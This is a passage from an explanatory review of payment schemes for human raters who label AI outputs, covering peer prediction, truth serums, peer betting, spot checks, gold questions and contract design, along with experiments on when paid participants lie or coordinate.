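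| 0 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |

In treatment 3, if everyone makes the same claim, any one player can gain $0.10 by switching to the other claim. In treatment 4, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to make the same claim every time, but this pays only $0.15, compared with $0.50 for honesty.

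Both designs deterred constant claims. Fewer than 2% of games in treatment 4 ended with everyone making the same claim. In treatment 3, fewer than 5% reached the remaining kind of coordination, in which three players always make one claim and the fourth always makes the other. But no game in either treatment ended with everyone honest.

Over half of the players in treatment 3 made claims nearly at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. They had little reason to keep looking for a better strategy, since four players who claim at random average $0.81 each and four honest players average $0.91. In treatment 4, players averaged $0.57, more than they would have earned by being honest. Whenever exactly three of the four claimed M&M's, those three earned $1.50 each.

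In a fifth treatment, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with about 15% in the first treatment. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. They suspect that the payment tables prompted players to look for strategies, and that the truth was the easiest answer under flat pay. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payments, though, because the players on flat pay also had no one to coordinate with.

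These results come from 824 games, after Gao and colleagues excluded 37 of the original 861 because a player lost connection. They inferred each player's strategy with a statistical model, and a simpler check of whether claims fitted a strategy gave almost identical results. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, so confusion about the basic task probably doesn't explain the lies.

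The experiment's main limitation is that honesty took no effort. Players only had to look at the candy, whereas raters have to read an output and think about it. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether peer prediction makes people work harder, which is what most payers want from it. The story given to players also made clear that they could claim either candy, while a company's instructions ask for honest judgements. Finally, the groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, and Gao and colleagues suggest that future experiments instead pair players at random from a large pool in each round.

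### When an honest answer takes work

Faltings and colleagues also object that the candy game required little effort and that repeated play differs greatly from normal crowd work. In their own experiment, Mechanical Turk workers counted the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The correct answer was 34, but some workers first read that such images contained 60 devices on average. A lazy worker could use this false hint as a shared cue and answer with something near 60.

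The researchers tested 14 combinations of payment and hint, with about 100 tasks for each before they removed workers who had already seen the photograph. The table shows how far the workers' average answer was from 34.

| Payment | Error without a hint | Error with the false hint |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 |
| Bonus for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 |
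| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.80 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 |

The researchers replaced the peer truth serum's formula with a rule that workers could read in a few seconds. Workers earned 1 cent for taking part and a bonus if their count was within 1 of another worker's. The bonus was 1 cent if the matching count was close to the current average and 6 cents otherwise. Workers who had read a false hint therefore had a reason to count for themselves and trust the result.

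The peer truth serum clearly did better than flat pay of 5 cents, but its lead over the plain matching bonus could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). A flat payment of 1 cent also reduced the error with the false hint, to 2.84, so the bonus may not explain the whole improvement. When the hint was correct, the serum made no significant difference. The payer also knew which number would mislead workers and built the payments around it, whereas a company rarely knows in advance which cue its raters will use.

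The Bayesian truth serum did badly even without a hint. It requires a prediction as well as an answer, which many workers found confusing. Under its three versions, 28.5% of workers called the task difficult and 78% found the instructions clear, compared with 9% and 95% under the other payments.

Paying workers simply for agreeing with each other has also worked on simple tasks. Faltings and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching a random peer improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching answers the payer already knew. But no answer in that task was much more common than the rest, so the result is weak evidence about how such a bonus would work when raters look for rare harms.

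Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) probably ran the experiment closest to a rater's job, reported in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*. They hired online workers to classify the content of a website and compared many kinds of financial and social incentives. Workers were more accurate when they were asked to think about their peers' responses and had money at stake. Most other incentives had weak effects, and accuracy varied considerably with question difficulty.

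One of the financial incentives used a description of the Bayesian truth serum. Faltings and colleagues reused that wording in their counting task, where the serum produced the largest errors. Evidently, people given the same description can do good or bad work, depending on what else the task involves.

### Betting on other people's answers

In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested a simple payment rule. The payer announces what share of people it expects to answer "yes". Anyone who answers "yes" earns the actual share minus the announced share, and anyone who answers "no" earns the announced share minus the actual share.

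In the running example, the payer would announce that raters flag 20% of outputs. A rater who has flagged an output expects 40% of the others to flag it too, and earns 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20 units on average for reporting the flag. A rater who has not flagged it expects 15% of the others to flag it, and earns +0.05 on average for reporting "not harmful". These expected gains match those under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, but the payer must know the 20% in advance.

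In the first experiment, honesty required effort. On Prolific, 210 US students saw ten pairs of virtual boxes containing yellow and blue balls and had to guess which box in each pair was the "actual" one. Before guessing, they could draw one ball from the actual box as a signal, but only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits.

One group received a flat £3.25. A second received the same amount, plus 20 pence for each right guess and minus 20 pence for each wrong one. The third gained or lost money by peer betting, with stakes set to give about the same expected reward for a correct guess. Compared with flat pay, paying for accuracy made students 23 percentage points more likely to do the counting. Peer betting increased the rate by 14 to 16 points, about two thirds of that effect, without using the right answers.

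Students who drew a ball usually chose the box it pointed to, however they were paid. So peer betting changed how many students did the work more than it changed what they reported afterwards. This fits the candy game, where most people on flat pay honestly reported a signal they received for free. If a company's raters skim outputs but rarely lie about what they have read, the main benefit of peer betting would be the extra effort.

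The students knew exactly how betting worked, because they had read worked examples and answered quiz questions about the rewards. They had less chance than the candy players to learn to coordinate, because they didn't play many rounds in the same small group. The experiment shows that people will work for a payment based on their peers, but it doesn't test how well the effect lasts once raters have more experience with the scheme.

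### When people have something to hide

In other experiments, people had reasons to lie besides saving effort. Gao and colleagues identify a 2012 survey as the only earlier experiment meant to evaluate the incentives of a peer prediction mechanism. The researchers asked 2,155 psychologists at major US universities whether they had ever used any of ten questionable research practices. They told one group that they would donate to charity for each respondent. They told the other group that the size of the donation would be determined by the Bayesian truth serum, a formula meant to reward truthful answers.

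Admissions of stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as predicted rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. These were the only two clear differences among the ten practices. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but so few people admitted it that the increase could have been chance. In general, the serum had a larger effect on practices that psychologists found harder to defend.

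The respondents received a link to the article on the serum but no explanation of the scoring. They may have admitted more because they believed that lying would cost a charity money, whether or not the formula could detect a lie. There was also no record of what the psychologists had really done, so the analysis assumes that more admissions mean more honesty, which is reasonable for behaviour that people prefer to deny.

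Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) measured lying directly, though only for groups, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for every "heads" they reported. They also told about half of the workers that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top-scoring third would receive 50 cents. Honest workers would report tails 50% of the time. Workers reported tails 43% of the time without the serum and 47% with it, so the gap from 50% shrank by more than half.

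This improvement apparently came from the announcement that somebody could detect lies, because the formula can't easily explain it. One person's coin flip gives no information about another's, so a worker who got tails had no reason to expect more tails from others. If everyone else were honest, reporting heads or tails would earn the same information score on average, and reporting heads would still earn the extra cent.

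A second experiment supports this reading. Another 3,007 workers rolled a die five times and earned a cent for each point they reported. Some only read about the algorithm, while others also saw a score next to each possible answer. Both groups reported more honestly than workers without the serum. Showing the scores made no further significant difference to the individual rolls workers reported, but it changed the distribution of their totals.

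Baillon and colleagues also tried peer betting on a sensitive subject. Over two weeks in October and November 2020, they asked 642 students in the UK about eight situations that Covid-19 guidance advised against, such as sharing an elevator. One group received flat pay, a second received flat pay and saw how many people had answered "true" the week before, and a third bet against those figures.

When the statements said that something had happened at least once, betting raised the share of "true" answers by 8 to 11 percentage points over flat pay. Seeing the previous week's figures alone did not have this effect. When the statements said "at least twice", betting made no difference. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find repeated breaches harder to excuse, so the small sums at stake may have been too little to make people admit to them.

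Some of the extra admissions could have been strategic. The announced figures for the first week came from people on flat pay, so anyone who expected betting to increase admissions could profit by answering "true" regardless of their own behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because the second week's figures came from people who had been betting, and the effect was almost as large.

### A failed replication

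People have less reason to lie about abstract opinions. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen asked 706 people in the UK how strongly they agreed with seven statements on subjects such as torture, modesty and determinism. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that the serum changed the answers to four of the seven. The new study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data.

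Participants in the serum group read that an algorithm published in *Science* would score their truthfulness and that the top third would receive an extra £1, but not how the algorithm worked. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people on ordinary pay for any of the seven statements, though one difference only just missed significance. Schoenegger and Verheyen count this as a failure to replicate. They note that their sample could have missed small effects, and they don't rule out that the serum works for other questions.

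The result is compatible with the experiments on coins and research practices, because payment can't make people more honest if they already give their real opinion of determinism. The study also measured only whether answers changed, since nobody knows what the participants really thought. Still, the result weakens the case for adding a truth serum to opinion questions by default.

Two further groups tested parts of the Bayesian truth serum separately. One had the same chance of a £1 bonus, but for "quality" answers, and its answers did not differ significantly from those of participants on ordinary pay. The other received no bonus but predicted everyone's answers as well as giving their own, and its answers differed on one statement out of seven. This is weak evidence, but thinking about what others will say may change a rater's own judgement. If so, a company that asks raters for predictions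 would be paying for honest reports of altered opinions.

### Whether to explain the formula

Baillon and colleagues point out that in earlier truth-serum studies, researchers told participants that honesty was in their interest without explaining the payments. A positive result in such a study shows that people trust the researchers or fear detection. It doesn't show that the formula gives them the right incentives, because the same announcement might have worked as well with a meaningless formula.

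Explaining the payment formula can also increase misreporting, even when the payer observes the true outcome. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied the *binarized scoring rule*, which turns a quadratic score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Because a participant either wins the prize or doesn't, the rule should reward honesty whatever their attitude to risk. But participants misreported more when they had information about the incentives. When they chose directly among the possible payment schemes, most did not pick the one that should have been best for them.

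In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were false when participants had full information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. The false reports leaned towards the middle of the scale. Participants were most honest when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives.

The quadratic rule's payoffs may explain why participants are tempted to shift their reports toward 50%. Someone who believes that an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% wins the prize with probability 0.96 if the event doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does. Reporting 30% changes these probabilities to 0.91 and 0.51. A participant who compares the two reports sees a loss of 5 percentage points and a gain of 15, and may forget that the loss is four times as likely. The false report lowers the overall chance of winning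 from 0.84 to 0.83, which few people would notice from experience.

People's dislike of losses can also distort their reports. *Lossed in translation* describes an experiment with 183 students in Amsterdam that tested a quadratic rule rescaled for people who weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Most students gave relatively accurate reports under this rule, and the payer didn't need to measure each person's attitudes first. A payer could therefore correct for a common bias, but would first have to know which bias its raters have.

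In a 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz and colleagues conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest reports in practice. Peer betting nevertheless succeeded, and participants understood it well. A bettor only chooses between two answers, and a slight misunderstanding of the payments rarely changes which one looks better, whereas someone who reports a percentage can shift it by any amount. Schemes that collect yes-or-no labels may therefore be more robust to misunderstanding than schemes that collect probabilities.

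Withholding the numbers may not work for long, though it would be the simplest response for a payer. The participants who were honest without knowing the formula mostly took part once, for a few minutes. A rater who labels thousands of outputs can compare payments with answers, try other answers and discuss the results with colleagues. Gao and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk workers constantly exchange information on online forums, which the researchers monitored during their experiment to discourage discussion of the game.

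## Turning scores into wages, with or without a few checked answers

Raters may still not read the outputs when a payment formula makes honest judgement strictly the highest-paying choice, because reading takes effort. Under Miller and colleagues' method with the quadratic rule, a rater with honest peers averages 0.85 units per output by judging carefully and 0.8375 by always answering "not harmful" without looking, a difference of only 0.0125 units. If judging an output takes effort worth 10 cents to the rater, or 24 seconds of work at $15 an hour, each unit must be worth at least 0.10/0.0125 = $8. A payer who could observe the truth would need only $2.50 per unit, because examining an output would then add 0.04 units.

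### The cheapest payments

At $8 per unit, an honest rater earns $6.80 per output on average. The payer can subtract a fixed amount without changing which answer is best. Subtracting $6.70 would leave the rater an average of 10 cents, just enough to cover the effort. But a rater who said "not harmful" when the peer said "harmful" would owe $4.48, which happens to honest raters on 12% of outputs. If payments can't be negative, the payer can subtract at most $2.22, and each rating costs the payer an average of (0.85 − 0.2775) × 8 = $4.58.

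The payer can avoid most of this expense. Raters don't control the peer's report, so the payer can subtract one amount when the peer says "harmful" and another when the peer doesn't. Raters then earn $2.90 for agreeing on "harmful", $1.10 for agreeing on "not harmful" and nothing for disagreeing. The average cost falls to 98 cents.

Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, find the cheapest payments by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the payments for each combination of the rater's report and the peer's. A computer minimises the average payment to an honest rater under three kinds of constraint:

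- After every signal, the honest report must earn more than any false one, by at least as much as the rater could gain elsewhere from the lie.
- Honest reporting must cover the effort of making a report.
- No payment can be negative.

In an example where customers review a plumber, the cheapest payments average 7% of the price of the job, while payments based on the logarithmic, spherical and quadratic rules cost 17% to 22%. Across 2,000 randomly generated settings, scoring rules were also two to three times as expensive as the cheapest payments.

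The customers already know how well the plumber did, so these constraints don't cover the effort of reading. A payer who wants raters to read must add that careful judgement beats each unread answer by 10 cents. Let a be the payment when both raters say "harmful" and b the payment when neither does. In the running example, the two new constraints are

0.08a + 0.68b − 0.8b ≥ 0.10
0.08a + 0.68b − 0.2a ≥ 0.10.

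The cheapest solution is a = $2 and b = $0.50, which costs 50 cents per rating. The peer truth serum gives the same payments at 40 cents per unit of score.

| How the payer sets the payments | Average cost per rating |
|---|---|
| Quadratic rule, one amount subtracted | $4.58 |
| Quadratic rule, amount depends on the peer's report | $0.98 |
| Cheapest payments, one peer | $0.50 |
| Cheapest payments, two peers | $0.33 |
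| Cheapest payments if the payer sees the truth | $0.30 |

With two peers, the payer gives a rater $2.93 if the rater and both peers say "harmful", 34 cents if none of them does, and nothing otherwise. Jurca and Faltings prove that the minimum cost falls as the payer uses more peers. In their random settings, the savings were about 25% with two labels and 4% with eight, and came mainly from the second and third peers. For two labels, *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* proves that the cheapest payments reward only unanimous answers.

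Unanimous ratings are also the easiest for colluding raters to produce. If everyone says "harmful" without reading, each earns $2 per output under the cheapest one-peer payments and $2.93 under the two-peer version. A payer who minimises the cost of getting honest ratings without considering collusion therefore makes collusion very profitable. The payer must also know how often raters agree, as in Miller and colleagues' original method.

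Jurca and Faltings reduce costs further by discarding suspicious reports. Their filter is strictest with reports that fit badly with the others and would benefit the rater if false. In the plumber example, it lowers the average payment from 7% of the price to 2%, while dropping a useful report at most 2% of the time. A similar filter could discourage raters who want to influence the model, since discarded labels wouldn't affect it. Raters would still have to do the work of reading the outputs, and the filter might discard a correct warning that only one expert could give.

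### When the rater must reach a threshold

All these calculations compare average payments. Averages aren't enough if raters dislike risk, as Jurca and Faltings acknowledge, or if the company uses a cutoff score to decide who gets a bonus or who is dismissed.

Suppose two raters label the same two outputs, and the company scores them by correlated agreement, using each output once as the bonus task and once as the penalty task. In the running example, an honest rater scores 1 with probability 10.9%, −1 with probability 2.9%, and otherwise 0. A rater who gives both outputs the same label without reading them always scores 0. Honest labeling has the higher average score, but giving the same label twice is safer if the company dismisses anyone with a negative score.

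The peer truth serum has the opposite problem. Its highest payment is for agreeing on the rarest label, which here is "harmful". An honest rater receives it on 8% of outputs, while a rater who always says "harmful" receives it on 20%. If only the highest payment counts towards a bonus, always saying "harmful" is the better strategy.

Zhang and colleagues defined the stronger guarantee that Chen and colleagues later proved for rankings, and they show how to obtain it for labels. The simplest method is a lottery in which the final score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, as in the binarized scoring rule.

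The drawback is the extra randomness. Zhang and colleagues measure its effect by *sensitivity*, which is the rate at which the expected score rises with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. Effort is the share of outputs that the rater judges rather than guesses. If the score is plain agreement over 100 outputs, a single lottery reduces sensitivity tenfold. Running a separate lottery for each output, or each pair of outputs, and averaging them recovers part of the loss.

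Their *enforced agreement* mechanism avoids lotteries. For yes-or-no labels, it works as follows.

1. The payer sets a quota, such as 20 "harmful" labels out of 100.
2. If a rater gives more than 20, the payer changes randomly chosen ones to "not harmful" until 20 remain. If there are too few, it changes labels in the other direction.
3. The rater's score is the share of the resulting labels that match an honest peer's.

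The payer needs the changed labels only for scoring and can train its model on the originals. A rater who always says "not harmful" would match the peer on 80 outputs under plain agreement. With the quota, the payer changes 20 random labels to "harmful", and the expected number of matches drops to 68, compared with about 75 for an honest rater.

Lying can't improve the chance of reaching any score. Because of the quota, each time a lie causes a flagged output to be labeled "not harmful", an unflagged one is labeled "harmful" instead. In the running example, this swap reduces the chance of a match on the "harmful" label from 40% to 15%, and on the "not harmful" label from 85% to 60%, so every threshold becomes harder to reach. The proof works for any quota if the peer is honest and the two raters' signals are positively correlated.

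The table gives the sensitivity of several scores for 100 outputs in the running example.

| Score | Sensitivity | Is honesty best for every threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated agreement, averaged over all pairs of outputs | 2.03 | No |
| Enforced agreement, quota of 20 | 1.84 | Yes |
| Enforced agreement, quota of 50 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Peer truth serum, one lottery per output | 1.15 | Yes |
| Correlated agreement, one lottery per pair | 0.57 | Yes |

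Enforced agreement with a quota of 20 needs about a fifth more outputs than ordinary correlated agreement to be equally informative. A payer who doesn't know how common flags are can use a quota of 50, but then needs more than two and a half times as many. The quota also doesn't stop raters from using shared cues. If it is 50 and all raters judge by length, they match on every output, while honest raters match on about 55.

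On real labels of chemical compounds, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the scores with the stronger guarantee, unless the two labels were almost equally common. In their simulation of 50 raters who each judged 50 items, with a bonus for roughly the top quarter, enforced agreement needed the smallest budget to sustain a given effort. Its advantage over payments proportional to a score grew with the effort required. With more than two labels, though, enforced agreement loses the stronger guarantee, and the peer truth serum with lotteries was the most sensitive alternative.

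### Are the scores fair to individuals?

Suppose one rater judges all 100 outputs, while an equally skilled colleague judges 80 and guesses the rest. Under enforced agreement with a quota of 20, the colleague's expected score is only 0.37 standard deviations lower, so the colleague would score higher about 40% of the time. Even with 1,000 outputs each, this would happen in nearly one comparison in five. A company that dismissed the lower scorer would therefore often dismiss the more careful rater.

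Xu and colleagues prove that, in certain settings, more sensitive scores are also fairer in this sense. Scores that respond more strongly to effort, relative to their noise, follow the quality of raters' work more closely. In these settings, a payer therefore doesn't have to choose between motivating raters and ranking them accurately.

Rating more outputs reduces the role of luck in a rater's pay, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of following a popular shortcut or the penalty for seeing dangers that peers miss. The payer needs information from outside the group of raters to correct those problems.

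### Checking a few answers

A payer who can have an expert check some outputs doesn't need to compare raters with their peers. The payer can instead reward raters for matching the expert on checked outputs and pay a flat fee for the rest. Suppose the expert is always right and checks a random 10% of outputs after the raters have answered. In the running example, the lowest payments that make reading worthwhile are $10 for a correct "harmful" and $2.50 for a correct "not harmful", on checked outputs only. With these payments, honesty is a rater's best strategy whatever the other raters do. The payments average 30 cents per output, plus the expert's fee.

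Checking only 1% of outputs and multiplying the payments by ten would cost the same 30 cents and reduce spending on experts. But raters would then depend on rare payments of $25 or $100, which matters to those who dislike risk.

Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction can increase the number of checks needed, even though it uses extra information. They compare how often the payer must check when raters get flat pay for unchecked outputs and when peer prediction sets that pay.

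Suppose Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays $5 per unit, and the payer scores checked outputs in the same way, with the expert in place of the peer. An honest rater averages 0.16 units on checked outputs, because a careful label matches the truth 84% of the time on the same output and 68% on different ones. A rater who goes by length averages 0. With flat pay for the rest, a check probability of p makes honesty dominant if

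p × 0.16 × 5 ≥ 0.10, or p ≥ 12.5%.

If the payer uses peer prediction for unchecked outputs, raters who all go by length earn 0.5 × 5 = $2.50 on each of them, while honest raters earn $0.40. For honesty to pay at least as much overall, the checks must satisfy

0.40(1 − p) + 0.80p − 0.10 ≥ 2.50(1 − p), or p ≥ 76%.

More checks are needed with peer payments because these payments reward the coordination that the checks are meant to prevent. The payer must outweigh the profit raters make by coordinating, whereas with flat pay it only has to persuade each rater separately.

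Gao and colleagues' general theorem assumes that, if there were no checks and effort were no burden, the lazy strategy would be an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as well as honesty. They show that all the universal mechanisms they know of meet this condition if raters share a cue that takes no effort to observe and divides outputs evenly among the labels. For mechanisms that collect predictions, the scoring rule must also be symmetric. The theorem also treats the chance of a check as fixed in advance and leaves out the total amount paid, which suits grades or points better than wages.

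The comparison also requires peer prediction to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, not just an equilibrium. In the example, honesty is already an equilibrium without any checks, because a rater with honest peers gains 40 cents for 10 cents' worth of effort. Peer prediction removes the need for checks if raters can't coordinate, but it may not reduce the number needed at all if they share an obvious cue.

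Xu and colleagues later proposed a comparison that is more favourable to peer-based scoring. Their *spot check equivalence* is the share of outputs a payer would have to check to match the performance of a given peer-based score. If the payer in the running example scores both kinds of comparison by correlated agreement, comparing every output with one honest peer is as informative as checking 31% of outputs against the truth. This measure assumes that raters have settled on an equilibrium in which they make an effort, so it doesn't answer Gao and colleagues' concern that they may settle on a lazy one.

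Another way to combine checks with peer comparisons is to arrange raters in layers. In a design by de Alfaro and colleagues, as described by Gao and colleagues, experts check only the top layer, and each lower layer is paid for agreeing with the one above. If the top layer has reason to be honest, so does the second, and so on down, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. But raters must know which layer they are in and trust that every layer above will follow the same reasoning.

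The payer can also let the chance of a check depend on what people report. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) applies this idea to people who state their own competence and are paid or graded accordingly. In one version, anyone who claims 0.5 or less receives 0.5 without a check. A claim of t above 0.5 is checked with probability (t − 0.5)/t, and anyone caught exaggerating receives nothing. A claim of 0.9 is therefore checked 44% of the time, and an exaggerated one earns 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.5 on average, which is never more than an honest claim would earn. Meir and colleagues prove that designs of this kind achieve the best possible trade-off between checks and overpayment if a check reveals competence exactly. For noisy checks, they use proper scoring rules to keep reports honest, but don't always achieve the best trade-off.

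### Asking raters the same question twice

Checks against an expert work less well when raters compare answers and there is no correct choice. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues assume that a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The chance that the rater agrees with an expert is

½ + ½ · c · η,

where c measures how strongly their preferences point in the same direction. If 70% of careful raters prefer the same answer in each pair, and the expert has the same 70% chance of preferring it, then c = 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who tosses a coin for a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 10,000 checks.

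Liu and colleagues also calculated how well any possible test of a rater's labels could do, even one given the population's true preferences. On three of four preference datasets, the best possible test would need 100 to 500 comparisons per rater. They point out that if a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford that many expert checks could have the experts do the labelling.

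Their alternative is *self-consistency monitoring*, in which the company repeats some comparisons and checks whether the rater gives the same answer. The formula is the same, but c is now close to 1, because careful people rarely change their minds. With c = 0.98, the careful rater repeats their choice 99% of the time and the less careful one 89%, so about 50 repeated comparisons are enough to separate them reasonably well. Raters with minority tastes also pass, since they only have to match their own earlier answers.

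Self-consistency can reveal random answers but not a systematic shortcut, so the method depends heavily on the assumption that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always chooses the longer answer is perfectly consistent. One who copies a chatbot that reverses its usual verdict 3% of the time would give the same answer to 94% of repeated questions. Raters might also recognise a repeated question and remember what they said.

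### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions can catch some of those shortcuts, because the payer knows the answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be clear enough that careful people agree on it, because if people are evenly split on a comparison, a thoughtful answer looks the same as a guess. The question should also look like the others, because raters who can recognise gold questions can be careful on those alone.

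One proposal for choosing gold questions is to use a reward model to find the comparisons with the most certain answers, then have experts review the selection. Among the 10% of comparisons a reward model was most certain about, its choices matched human labels over 90% of the time on most of six datasets. The suggested number of gold questions is a few tens to a hundred, because raters can more easily get around a small set.

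A study of 90 people on Prolific compared realistic gold questions with instructions such as "Please select the first option", which surveys often use to test attention. People who answered every gold question correctly were also more accurate on ordinary comparisons than those who made a mistake. This gap was larger for the realistic questions than for the instructions, so the realistic questions identified careful raters better. The study doesn't show how much harder people would work for a bonus on gold questions.

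Choosing questions this way also selects questions that AI models find easy, which makes gold questions even less useful for catching raters who copy a chatbot. Raters who answer easy questions correctly may still be careless on hard ones, where the company most needs their judgement.

### A bonus or a sliding scale

A company that has a measure of quality must decide how pay should depend on that measure. Liu and colleagues compare a *binary contract*, which adds a fixed bonus if the rater passes a test, with a *linear contract*, which pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure how far each contract falls short of an ideal in which the company can observe and pay for effort directly.

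With n checked or repeated items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the best binary contract (a bonus) and 1/n for the best linear one (a sliding scale). Raising n from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% of what it was with a bonus and 25% with a sliding scale. No other contract can beat the 1/n rate, although one might have a smaller constant. Liu and colleagues obtain the same rate for bonuses under a broader range of quality tests, including ones for written answers.

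The shortfall arises because raters dislike risk, so the company must pay them extra to accept uncertain wages. Under a linear contract, the uncertainty averages out as the number of checks grows. A bonus works less well because raters adjust their effort to the test. If more checks made a careful rater almost certain to pass, that rater could ease off slightly and still expect the bonus. Raters therefore settle just above the pass mark, where they still have a real chance of failing.

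Better checks help under both contracts. The shortfall also depends on how much each check reveals about effort (its *Fisher information*). In the example with 70% majorities, for a rater who is careful 80% of the time, one repeated comparison gives about as much information as 96 expert checks. If 95% of careful raters would choose the same answer as the expert, it gives only about twice as much as one expert check.

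These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found threshold bonuses cheaper than linear pay in simulations. The raters they simulated maximised average pay minus effort and didn't mind risk, but payments couldn't be negative. A bonus saves money in that setting because the company pays nothing to raters with low scores. Liu and colleagues show that if raters don't mind risk and the company can charge them, a linear contract reaches the ideal even with a single check. The better contract therefore depends on how much raters dislike uncertain pay and how far the company can reduce pay for low scores.
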